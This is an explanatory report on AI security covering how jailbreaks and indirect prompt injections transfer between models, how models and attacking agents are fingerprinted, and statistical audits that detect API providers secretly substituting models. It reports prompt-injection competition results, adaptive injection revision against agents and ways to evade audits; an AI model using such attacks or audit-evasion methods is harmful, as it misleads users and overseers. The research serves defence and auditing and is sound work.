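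Sometimes knowing a model's developer helps an attacker more than knowing the exact model. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 jailbreaks that had worked on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and replayed them on other models from OpenAI and other companies. GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each flatly refused at most four of the 40, while a Claude Opus model refused 26 and a Claude Sonnet model 25. An attacker with these jailbreaks would benefit from knowing whether an application ran Claude, but much less from knowing whether it ran GPT-5 or Gemini.

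The most useful evidence comes from a public competition. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents running on 13 models. To succeed, an injection usually had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep the user from noticing. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the 8,648 successful attacks on all the models. These are some of the results:

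| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

An attack's success against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, depended very heavily on which model the attack was developed against. This mattered much less when the target was a weaker model. An attacker whose attacks work on Opus hardly needs to identify the target, because those attacks work fairly well on the other models. An attacker with weaker attacks would identify the target mainly to learn whether it is worth trying.

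These figures are biased in both directions. Every attack in the collection had already succeeded at least once on its original model, which inflates the same-model rates. Participants could also inflate the cross-model rates by adapting an idea from one model to another. Only 44 of the attacks came from Opus.

The exact version can matter too. The same collection of attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, although part of that gap arises because some of the attacks were developed against the older model.

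An attacker gains little by addressing the model by name. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, tried this on a simulated banking assistant running GPT-4o. Their injection succeeded 12.69% of the time when it named no model, 14.25% when it named the right one and 11.1% when it named the wrong one. The researchers give no margins of error for these small differences. Using the customer's correct name raised the rate more, to 15.8%.

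### How much work does identification save?

Suppose an application runs one of 42 models, the number in LLMmap's main test, and an attacker can tailor one attack to each. Assume that each attack always works on its own model and never on another. Trying the attacks in random order takes (42 + 1) / 2 = 21.5 attempts on average. If the attacker first fingerprints the model, which takes eight questions, the first attack usually works.

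LLMmap is sometimes wrong, and then the attacker has to try the other 41 attacks, which takes another 21 attempts on average. At 95.3% accuracy, the expected number of attacks is

0.953 × 1 + 0.047 × 22 ≈ 2.0

Accuracy is 81.3% for models added to the database after training, and at that rate the attacker sends about 4.9 messages besides the eight questions. With the questions included, the total is roughly 10 to 13 messages instead of 21.5.

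Fingerprinting saves little money if each attack is cheap to prepare. At $1 per attack, it cuts the average cost from $21.50 to about $2. If each attack needs $500 of computing time and expert work, it cuts the average cost from $10,750 to about $1,000. But someone planning to attack hundreds of applications might prepare all 42 attacks anyway and reuse them. Identifying the model would then mainly reduce the number of attempts on each application.

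The result also depends heavily on how well attacks transfer between models. Suppose a tailored attack works half the time on its own model and 2% of the time on any other, which is loosely the case for Claude Opus 4.5. If every attempt is independent, an attacker who picks among the 42 kinds of attack at random needs about 32 attempts on average, while one who knows the model needs two. If the attacks instead work on any model at least 44% of the time, as the ones from Opus did, an attacker who doesn't know the model needs two or three attempts, which is fewer than the eight questions needed to identify it.

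As developers make their models harder to attack, identifying the model may save attackers more work, because they waste more effort if they prepare an attack for the wrong one. *SecPO* (2026) describes training Qwen3.6-27B to resist prompt injection. The training cut the success rate of attacks by about a factor of ten, and the attacks that still worked took more effort.

### Does it help to keep the model secret?

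One objection to keeping a model's identity secret is that an attacker can try every attack. Participants in the injection competition saw random aliases instead of model names, and they still broke all 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues show that the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, about one in every 200 attempts succeeded.

An attacker who doesn't know which model an application uses can make up for it by adapting to the target's responses. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents against injections collected from real websites. Without changes, the injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. A program then revised each failed injection in response to what the agent did, with up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and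 between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five. The program eventually succeeded against all seven agents on 284 of the 1,024 tasks, although it revised the injections separately for each agent.

Extra attempts cost money, and the operator may notice them. The program that Chen and colleagues used could reset the agent after each failure and inspect how it had carried out the task. Someone attacking a real application would get less feedback and leave evidence of failed injections. If they knew the model, they could do most of the trial and error on their own computer.

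This is probably the best argument that identification helps attackers, but two parts of it are untested. *LLMmap* asserts that preparing an attack elsewhere makes detection less likely, but does not measure how often operators notice repeated attempts. It is also unclear how often an injection perfected on a copy of the model would still work on an application with an unfamiliar system prompt and tools.

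An attacker can infer a withheld model name with little effort, using a method such as AdaptPrint, so an operator who wants to keep it secret has to alter the model's answers. Substituting another model's answers worked better against LLMmap than a fixed refusal did, but it would also give ordinary customers answers from the wrong model. Makers of operating systems could in theory standardise the details that identify a system without affecting how it works, but a language model is identified by its answers, so disguising it changes what the customer is paying for.

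Secrecy also hinders honest auditors. An auditor who misidentifies the model may accuse an honest supplier, whereas an attacker who guesses wrong can try again. The LLMmap paper says that anyone using the tool needs explicit permission from the application's owner, and warns that unauthorised probing could violate privacy policies or confidentiality agreements. The owner may refuse an honest auditor, but an attacker won't ask. A defence that mixes in other models' answers would make auditing harder still, because to an auditor it would look the same as partial substitution.

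Customers also lose out when the model is kept secret, because they can't look up its test results. In the competition, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A customer choosing an assistant to read their email would want to know where its model fell in that range, even though these rates don't measure how safe a finished product is. Secrecy seems to offer fairly weak protection against a determined attacker, while much of the harm it does falls on people who follow the rules. Telling auditors but not the public which model is used would avoid some of that harm.

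### Identifying the attacker's model

Defenders can also use fingerprinting when the attacker is an AI agent. Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, worked out that one attacker was using a DeepSeek model with a harness called Hermes Agent because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. Defenders normally see only the requests and commands that reach their own systems.

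The decoy servers in *Say Shibboleth* are designed for this situation. Each one offers something useful to the agent, such as a set of access keys, but requires it to complete plausible paperwork first. The agent may have to name its model, and the server rejects placeholders and the names of retired models that agents often borrow. Pasquini and colleagues found that the first name an agent gave was correct in 76% of runs, while the first valid name that wasn't on their list of borrowed names was correct in 89%.

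Two of the decoys also make the agent write text, such as a log entry or a plan for undoing a change. A program counts the short letter sequences in this text, gives more weight to the distinctive ones and finds the known model with the most similar average profile. Defenders can add a new model by storing a few samples of its writing, much as with LLMmap's database.

The researchers tested 15 models, most of them in three different harnesses, on seven kinds of attack. The results on the two decoys that collected writing were:

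| Evidence | Correct model identified |
|---|---|
| Name given by the agent | 88–90% |
| Writing style | 36–54% |
| Name if valid, otherwise writing style | 90–92% |

Identifying agents by writing style was much more accurate than random guessing, which would be right about 7% of the time, but most of the combined accuracy came from agents giving their real names. The combined accuracy held up when the researchers tested on a harness or a kind of attack left out of the training data. The study included few proprietary models because the most capable ones refused to carry out the attacks.

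When Pasquini and colleagues told six of the models to lie, the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of identifying the models by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. These figures are higher than in the main test, perhaps because this test used only six models and one kind of attack.

The researchers then changed the rule so that the system accepted a name only if it had writing samples for that model, which raised the combined accuracy from 8% to 79%. But the three fake names all belonged to models outside the test. If an attacker told the agent to use the name of one of the 15 tested models, the system would still accept it.

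Writing style reveals little about the harness, so another decoy tests how the attacker's harness handles routine jobs. Some harnesses hide passwords before the model can read them. Harnesses also differ in how long they let a slow command run and whether they run several commands at once. Using these clues, the researchers identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. Claude Opus 5 was the only model run in Claude Code and ran in no other harness, so the test can't fully separate that model from its harness.

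The decoys also worked better than a prompt injection that asked the agent to identify itself. In a comparison with five models, the decoy got the model's true name in 14 of 15 runs, and the injection got it in none of 30. The agents recognised the injection as an attack, and many then concluded that the server was a trap.

Knowing the model and harness could help defenders track the same tools across attacks and test their defences against them, but it doesn't reveal who launched an attack. The researchers have put a few decoys on the internet, and one recorded an agent using DeepSeek-V4.1 in a harness called DeepSeek Harness, neither of which had been part of their tests. The writing-style method could not have identified that model, because it had no samples of the model's writing.

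## How can an outsider test whether the named model is being served?

A customer who pays for a named model can compare the endpoint's responses with those of a reference copy of that model, without searching a database of candidates. Even two copies of the same model normally give somewhat different responses, because a language model picks each token partly at random. The customer therefore has to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

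### The null hypothesis

Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Write P(y | x) for the probability that the reference model gives response y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) for the same probability at the endpoint. The test starts from a null hypothesis that there is no difference:

H₀: Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every response y and every prompt x in the test

The alternative hypothesis is that the probabilities differ for at least one prompt. The auditor calculates a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value falls below a limit chosen in advance, often 5%, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis and flags the endpoint.

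That limit should cap the false positive rate, the share of honest endpoints that the test flags. The power of a test is the share of substituted endpoints that it flags. Power depends on the substitute, how many requests the substitute answers and how many responses the auditor collects. Neither figure means much without the other, since a test that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero.

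### Comparing two sets of responses

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a practical audit. They measure the difference between two sets of responses with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two responses are. If p and p′ are two responses from the reference model and q and q′ are two from the endpoint, all to the same prompt, then

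MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

where E means the average over all the responses the models might give. The first two terms measure how much each model's responses resemble one another, and the last measures how much they resemble the other model's. If the endpoint serves the reference model, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. The audit averages the result over the prompts.

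For the kernel, Gao and colleagues chose a simple one related to the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two sequences differ. Their kernel counts the positions at which two responses have the same token:

k(y, y′) = number of positions i where yᵢ = y′ᵢ

With one-word answers, the kernel is 1 if the words match and 0 if they don't. *AgentProv* (2026), which describes an audit based on the tools that AI agents choose, shows that with such a kernel the MMD is the squared distance between the two sets of answer frequencies.

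Suppose an auditor asks the reference model and the suspect endpoint for a colour four times each. The reference model answers blue, blue, blue, red, and the suspect endpoint answers blue, red, red, red.

| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Matching pairs | Share matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference with reference | 6 | 3 | 0.500 |
| Suspect with suspect | 6 | 3 | 0.500 |
| Reference with suspect | 16 | 6 | 0.375 |

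The estimated MMD is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25. Computing the squared distance directly from the observed frequencies would give 0.5, which is too high because it counts every answer as a match with itself. The standard unbiased estimate, set out in *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), leaves out these self-pairs.

The auditor can use a permutation test to judge whether 0.25 is large. If the null hypothesis is true, it makes no difference which endpoint produced which answer, so the auditor can pool the eight answers and recalculate the MMD for every way of splitting them into two groups of four. Of the 70 possible splits, 34 give a value of at least 0.25. The p-value is 34/70, or about 0.49, so the auditor has no reason to suspect a difference. But if each endpoint had given 40 answers in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.000015.

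Long responses can be split in too many ways to list, so the auditor tries a large random selection of splits. Gao and colleagues mostly used another method, which draws many new pairs of sets of responses from the reference model and records how far apart the two sets in each pair are. This method requires many more reference responses than the permutation test but can have more power.

The Hamming kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. Suppose one model answers "red apple" half the time and "green pear" half the time, while another splits its answers evenly between "red pear" and "green apple". The two models never give the same answer, but the MMD is zero because each word is equally common in its position. An exact-match kernel would distinguish these models and, with enough data, any two models. However, two 50-token responses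 are almost never identical, so this kernel may find no matches in a small sample. The Hamming kernel usually did better in the researchers' experiments.

### How sensitive the test is

Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, in five languages, and collected an average of ten responses per extract from each side. The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of the models. The results varied a lot from model to model, as these examples show:

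| Model | 4-bit copy flagged | 8-bit copy flagged | Watermarked copy flagged | Unchanged model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% | 6% |

The test flagged an 8-bit copy of Gemma-2 9B no more often than the original, so a customer couldn't tell from a pass whether the host had substituted the 8-bit copy. An auditor can't assume that the test's power measured on one model applies to another.

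Replacing the whole model is much easier to detect. Different models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers compared these responses character by character, which makes the test less sensitive. It still detected every swap among 13 models, except for some pairs within the Llama family that it detected less reliably, such as Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.1 70B (75% of the time). It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the researchers trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia text.

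In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies offered for four Llama models. They accepted either full precision or 16-bit precision, so they flagged an endpoint only if its responses differed from both. They flagged 11 of the 31: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than $1.

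One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says none of the companies heard about the work before publication.

When the test flags a service, the cause of the difference is still unknown. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, which suggests a swap. But its responses to the same prompt were also unusually alike, which a sampling setting could have caused, and the researchers found that the test easily detects a change of temperature alone. The survey is also two years old, so the services may have changed since.

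### Subtle changes and partial substitution

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several software tests on substitutes that a provider might plausibly use. They trained text classifiers to distinguish a model's responses from those of a quantized copy, but the classifiers were right only about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Benchmark scores barely changed either. This is unsurprising, since quantization is meant to save money without making the model noticeably worse.

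Benchmarks can still expose badly run endpoints, including some that He and colleagues found with tests of multi-step maths. Matching scores are weaker evidence that two endpoints serve the same thing, because two models can get the same score with different mistakes. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on a set of coding problems, differences in accuracy were only moderately related to the MMD (R² = 0.392). In one comparison, both endpoints nearly always failed, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

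Cai and colleagues also found that statistical tests lose much of their power if the provider substitutes only some of the traffic, such as 20% of requests. The formula for the MMD shows why. If a substitute R answers a share ε of the requests, the endpoint's responses follow the mixture Q = (1 − ε)P + εR, and

MMD(P, Q) = ε² × MMD(P, R)

If a provider sends only a fraction of requests to a substitute model, the average response moves only that fraction of the way towards the substitute, and the MMD is the square of that distance. At 20% substitution, the MMD is 4% of what it would be for a complete swap, and at 10% it is 1%. Doubling the number of responses roughly halves the chance variation in the estimate, so an audit that needed 250 responses to catch a complete swap might need about 25,000 to catch the same substitute at 10%.

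Log probabilities provide a stronger signal where an API returns them. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave a token it produced. If the original model gives a word a probability of 90% and a quantized copy gives it 88%, the log probabilities are −0.105 and −0.128, so a single response could show the difference. An auditor who saw only the text would have to estimate both percentages by counting, and would need nearly 4,000 responses from each endpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

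Many APIs don't return log probabilities, and those that do don't return exactly the same numbers each time. The later version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* is more pessimistic about them than the first. It calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and concludes that this natural variation defeats the methods based on log probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that averaging the log probabilities of a single output token over repeated requests is enough for a somewhat easier task, monitoring an API for changes. Comparing an endpoint with its own past avoids some of the differences between companies' hardware, which probably explains part of the disagreement. A dishonest relay could also invent the numbers, since it controls the whole response.

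### Allowing for differences between honest hosts

So far, the null hypothesis has assumed one correct way to run the model, or at most two. But honest hosts differ in their settings and in less obvious ways, such as the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each message starts and ends. The standard template for Llama 3.1 includes the current date. Gao and colleagues worked out from token counts that the companies in their survey were using the older Llama 3 template, so they had to use it too for a fair comparison. A few months later, Together AI had switched to the template with the date.

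An auditor who ignores these differences will accuse honest hosts. One solution is to widen the null hypothesis so that it covers a whole set C of acceptable configurations:

H₀: for some configuration c in C, Q(y | x) = P_c(y | x) for every response y and every prompt x in the test

This is called a composite null hypothesis. It protects honest hosts but makes substitution harder to prove, because the auditor must show that none of the acceptable configurations explains the responses. *API-TAIL*, an October 2026 preprint by Mei and colleagues, proposes a way to widen the null hypothesis without losing so much power. Its central idea is that an honest host's settings affect all the responses, whereas a partial substitute affects only the responses it writes.

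API-TAIL works only for open-weight models, because the auditor needs to run a copy of the claimed model. The auditor sends each prompt once, and then uses the copy to calculate how surprising each response is. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. At each position t, the copy also gives the surprisal to expect on average, Hₜ, and its variance, σₜ². If sₜ is the surprisal of the token that the endpoint actually returned, the score for the whole response is

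z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

A score near zero means the response is about as surprising as the model's own responses usually are. Suppose the model gives one token a 90% chance and another a 10% chance at each step of a 30-token response. On average, it would choose the unlikely token three times. If the response contains eight unlikely tokens, the score is about 3.0, which would be rare if the claimed model had written the response.

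The audit then has three steps:

1. The auditor recalculates the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and picks the temperature at which they add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the effect of the host's settings, even if the host never disclosed them.
2. They count the responses that still score above 3.
3. They compare the count with a threshold. To set it, they run the claimed model themselves under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations, including several with penalties, and simulate many honest audits of each. The threshold is high enough that no configuration exceeds it in more than about 5% of audits.

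Mei and colleagues tested this on 26 endpoints that they considered honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it. Some requests used fixed settings and limited answers to 30 tokens, while others used the host's default settings and allowed up to 400 tokens. They collected 143,955 responses, including those from the substitutes. With 200 requests per audit, the false positive rate was at most 6.9% for each of the 26 endpoints.

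They then measured power against 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and request type. When the substitute answered 10% of requests, power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations, and the median was 99%. These are some of the results with 200 requests:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Answers | Power at 5% | Power at 10% | Power at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
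| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | Short | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, third-party host | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, third-party host | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Long | 95% | 100% | 100% |

All three combinations below 69% involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. Doubling the requests to 400 raised one from 33% to 62% and another from 42% to 71%, but made no difference to the third, the near-total failure on long answers from the developer's own platform mentioned earlier. This gap is serious because a provider that hasn't finished upgrading can easily serve the old release instead.

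The test's power depends heavily on choosing the temperature to fit the responses. Fixing it at 1 instead reduced power at 10% substitution to about zero in three of the four main comparisons, because the threshold had to be high enough for every acceptable temperature. Power also depends on the auditor having a full copy of the model. Using only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, roughly what many APIs reveal, reduced power on Qwen's long answers from 69% to 8%.

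Mei and colleagues gave two older tests the same widened null hypothesis, and both had zero power against 10% substitution with 200 requests. One was the MMD test, and the other was the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, which ranks each response from the endpoint among a local copy's responses to the same prompt. Mei and colleagues had developed a rival method, and they had to adapt both tests for the comparison. In the main comparison, they ran the MMD test with only two responses per prompt from each side, although Gao and colleagues had used about ten. A separate check with ten also detected nothing, which is plausible given how quickly the MMD shrinks when ε is small.

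Mei and colleagues judged the 26 endpoints honest from the hosts' documentation and a short check of whether they obeyed temperature settings. If one of them was secretly substituting a model, the study would have counted flagging it as a false alarm and missing it as a success. The researchers simulated the dishonest endpoints by mixing real responses from the substitute with responses they generated from the claimed model. A real provider might not mix its traffic so evenly.

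API-TAIL is not a reliable way for a customer to check for promised 16-bit precision, because its acceptable configurations include 8-bit and 4-bit copies. On short answers, it flagged the 4-bit endpoints at most about 1% of the time. On long answers, it never flagged Qwen's 4-bit endpoints but flagged Gemma's between 2% and 53% of the time. Some of those Gemma endpoints also ignored the requested temperature or added a system prompt.

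### Testing a model whose weights are private

For a proprietary model such as Claude or GPT, the auditor can use the developer's official API as the reference. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed a cheap test for this situation. It consists of five simple questions in which the model must choose from a fixed set of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Different models pick different options more often, even when the choice is supposed to be random.

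The auditor asks the official endpoint each question 1,000 times and stores the results, then asks the relay each question 50 times. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts and gives a p-value. The method then combines the five p-values with a formula that gives most weight to the smallest:

T = average of tan[π(½ − pⱼ)] over the five questions

combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

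Suppose four of the questions give p-values of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001. Their average is 0.4, which would hide the result from the one question that distinguishes the models. The formula gives 0.005, so the auditor would flag the relay.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, substituting each one for each of the others. For the four claimed models they studied in most detail, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time when a relay served only the claimed model or only a substitute. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and collecting the reference answers cost at most $0.96. The same stored answers can help identify the substitute. In simulations, ten answers per question were enough to pick the right model from 15 candidates 99.9% of the time.

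The test is much less reliable when an honest relay changes the settings. The researchers tried up to 26 such changes on each of four models, without swapping the model. With minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time. But DeepSeek Flash almost never passed after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case, and GPT-6 Sol failed every time after larger ones. A customer whose relay fails the test should probably ask about hidden instructions before accusing it of swapping the model.

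An official endpoint is also a weaker reference than a local copy, because its outputs reflect any tools or hidden instructions the developer has added, and the auditor has to trust that the developer is serving the model it names.

### How many requests are enough?

A test can't detect a substitute that never answers any of its requests. If each request independently has a probability ε of going to the substitute, the chance that n requests all miss it is

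(1 − ε)ⁿ

If 10% of requests go to a substitute model, an auditor who sends eight requests, the number LLMmap uses, has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of getting no answers from the substitute. The auditor needs 29 requests for a 95% chance of getting at least one answer from it, since 0.9²⁹ is about 4.7%.

| Share of requests substituted | Chance that 8 requests all miss it | Requests needed for a 95% chance of one substituted answer |
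|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 11 |
| 10% | 43% | 29 |
| 5% | 66% | 59 |
| 1% | 92% | 299 |

To detect a substitute, an auditor must receive at least one of its answers, but that isn't enough, because the auditor doesn't know which answers came from it. In an API-TAIL audit of 200 requests with 10% substitution, about 20 answers come from the substitute, and the chance of getting none is less than one in a billion. But on short answers, the threshold for Qwen3.8-27B was seven abnormal answers, so the audit flagged an endpoint only if it found at least eight. It detected substitution with Qwen3.6-27B 33% of the time, which suggests that a typical audit found only six or seven abnormal answers and that most of the older model's answers must have looked normal.

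Estimating the share of requests a provider substitutes takes more requests than detecting a complete swap. Miao and colleagues simulated relays that sent a constant share of requests to a substitute model. When the true share was 50%, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests. With 2,500 requests, it was below 2 points for every share they tried.

These calculations assume that requests go to the substitute at random. Suppose a provider uses a cheaper model only during the busiest 2.4 hours of the day, which account for a tenth of its traffic. An auditor who sends 200 requests on a quiet morning will get no answers from the substitute, so it would be better to spread them over a week.

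### What a pass doesn't show

A passed test means that the auditor didn't find a difference large enough to rule out chance. A difference may still exist, and how reassuring a pass is depends on the test's power to detect the changes the customer is worried about. Together AI, for example, passed every test in the 2024 survey, although it was one of only two companies that disclosed changes that could affect the model's responses (in its case, quantization).

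A pass also applies only to the kind of traffic the auditor sampled. In the same survey, Amazon's version of Llama-3 8B passed on Wikipedia text and code but failed on general instructions. Groq's and Fireworks's versions of Llama-3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia text but failed on code. An auditor who had used only Wikipedia text would have cleared all three. Miao and colleagues note that a relay might also choose the model based on the customer's service tier or the current load. They turned off the models' reasoning where they could, so their results are weak evidence about requests that ask for careful reasoning. It is safest to test with prompts similar to the customer's, sent through the customer's own account.

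The result can also go out of date as soon as the provider changes something. Regular testing helps, but it produces more false alarms. A customer who tests weekly with a 5% false positive rate has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent. Lowering that chance to 5% would require a false positive rate of about 0.1% per test, and each test would then miss more real substitutions. A customer could retest a flagged endpoint with new requests before complaining.

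Gao and colleagues note that an auditor can use an endpoint's own earlier responses as the reference. This is convenient when no trusted copy is available, but it can only detect changes. If the provider was already serving a substitute when the auditor collected the first responses, the endpoint will keep passing as long as the provider serves that same substitute.

Cai and colleagues warn that a provider that recognises an audit can send it to the named model while still serving a substitute to everyone else. An audit that asks the same five multiple-choice questions 50 times each would be quite easy to recognise. API-TAIL and the rank-based test are less conspicuous because they use ordinary prompts and need only one response to each. However, even ordinary prompts can reveal an audit if they arrive in a burst from a new account.

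A dishonest provider may be able to pass a test without recognising it. Mei and colleagues cite 2026 research showing that a cheap model can be trained to pass common fingerprint checks. Providers gain more from preparing for a fixed set of published questions as more auditors use it, so a pass on private prompts that change between audits is better evidence.

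## How often do paid services appear to run a different model?

No study has measured how often paid services across the whole market run a different model from the one they name. The most detailed evidence concerns shadow APIs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 24 endpoints from three of these resellers with the developers' official endpoints. Eleven of the 24 (46%) failed a fingerprint check. Most of the 11 probably behaved differently from the official service, but the fingerprints are much weaker evidence of which model answered.

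### Finding the resellers

The researchers began with papers accepted in 2024 at the ICLR and ACL conferences. Of these, 2,113 had public code, and 92 of those projects called a language model through an API. In 21 of the 92 (23%), the code kept an official model name but sent the requests to a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the resellers' addresses, which led them to more projects and, through those, more resellers. They repeated the search until they found nothing new, ending with 17 resellers and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed.

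The 23% measures how often researchers used a shadow API. Many of them may have got the model they paid for, but neither they nor their readers can check. Most of these researchers worked in places such as China, where access to some proprietary models is restricted. Fifteen of the 17 resellers were individuals with no verifiable identity, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the results were written up.

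The researchers audited three resellers, which they call A, E and H. They chose resellers that were popular, were open to the public and sold all the models in the study. Individuals ran A and E, and a registered company ran H. E bought access from more than 54 suppliers and labelled some of its routes as distilled, degraded or reverse-engineered. The researchers used only the routes E labelled official, so customers who chose its cheaper routes may have had worse results.

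### Eleven mismatches

Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each reseller. They used LLMmap, with a database enlarged to 60 models, and measured the straight-line distance between signatures. An endpoint failed if the nearest signature belonged to a model other than the one on sale. These are the 11 failures:

| Model sold | Reseller | Nearest signature | Distance | Distance for the official endpoint |
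|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A | GLM-4-9B | 20.9 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5 | E | GLM-4-9B | 23.5 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B | 23.4 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 19.8 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A | DeepSeek-Chat | 19.0 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | H | DeepSeek-Chat | 22.7 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o | 16.7 | 20.0 |
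| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A | Gemini-2.5-flash | 17.0 | 17.5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | E | Gemini-2.5-flash | 14.1 | 17.5 |

Another three endpoints matched the right model but were more than 25% further from its signature than the official endpoint was.

The most convincing case of a cheap substitute is H's GPT-4o-mini. Its answers matched the signature of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, more closely than the official GPT-4o-mini's answers matched GPT-4o-mini's own signature. H's version also did much worse than the official one on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems. Qwen2.5-7B itself, when tested directly, scored 3.3% on AIME, compared with 14.4% for the official GPT-4o-mini, but came within two points of it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A customer who checked only GPQA would probably not have noticed the swap.

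Four of the mismatches point to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, which would normally raise the reseller's costs. E charged $0.29 per million output tokens for Gemini-2.0-flash but apparently served Gemini-2.5-flash, which Google listed at $2.50. H charged $2.18 for GPT-5-mini but apparently served GPT-5, which cost $10. A reseller paying list prices would have lost money on every such request. A's mismatch on Gemini-2.0-flash is easier to explain because A charged $2.90, about seven times Google's price for that model and more than the price of Gemini-2.5-flash.

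LLMmap may have confused closely related models, as it did in its developers' tests. Alternatively, resellers with a pool of accounts may have sent requests to whichever model had unused quota. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The matches between two GPT-5 endpoints and GLM-4-9B are also doubtful. LLMmap always returns some match, and these endpoints' answers were further from GLM-4-9B's signature than any of the eight official endpoints' answers were from their own. The two endpoints also scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, which a model with nine billion parameters could hardly do. They may have run GPT-5 with hidden instructions or different settings, or some other strong model.

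H's DeepSeek-Chat probably wasn't Gemma-2-9B either. On 1,273 medical exam questions, the official DeepSeek-Chat scored 73% and H's version scored 72%. If two models with those scores made independent mistakes, they would both be right or both be wrong on about 60% of the questions. Different models tend to miss the same questions, so agreement should be higher than that, but H's version agreed with the official one on 94%. E's DeepSeek-Chat, which passed the fingerprint check, agreed with the official one on 97%. The simplest explanation is that H was serving a DeepSeek model in some unusual configuration.

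DeepSeek releases its models' weights, so a reseller can serve the named model through another hosting company instead of buying access from DeepSeek. That company may run the model at a different precision or with different settings, which might explain some of the four DeepSeek mismatches.

### Could the failures be false alarms?

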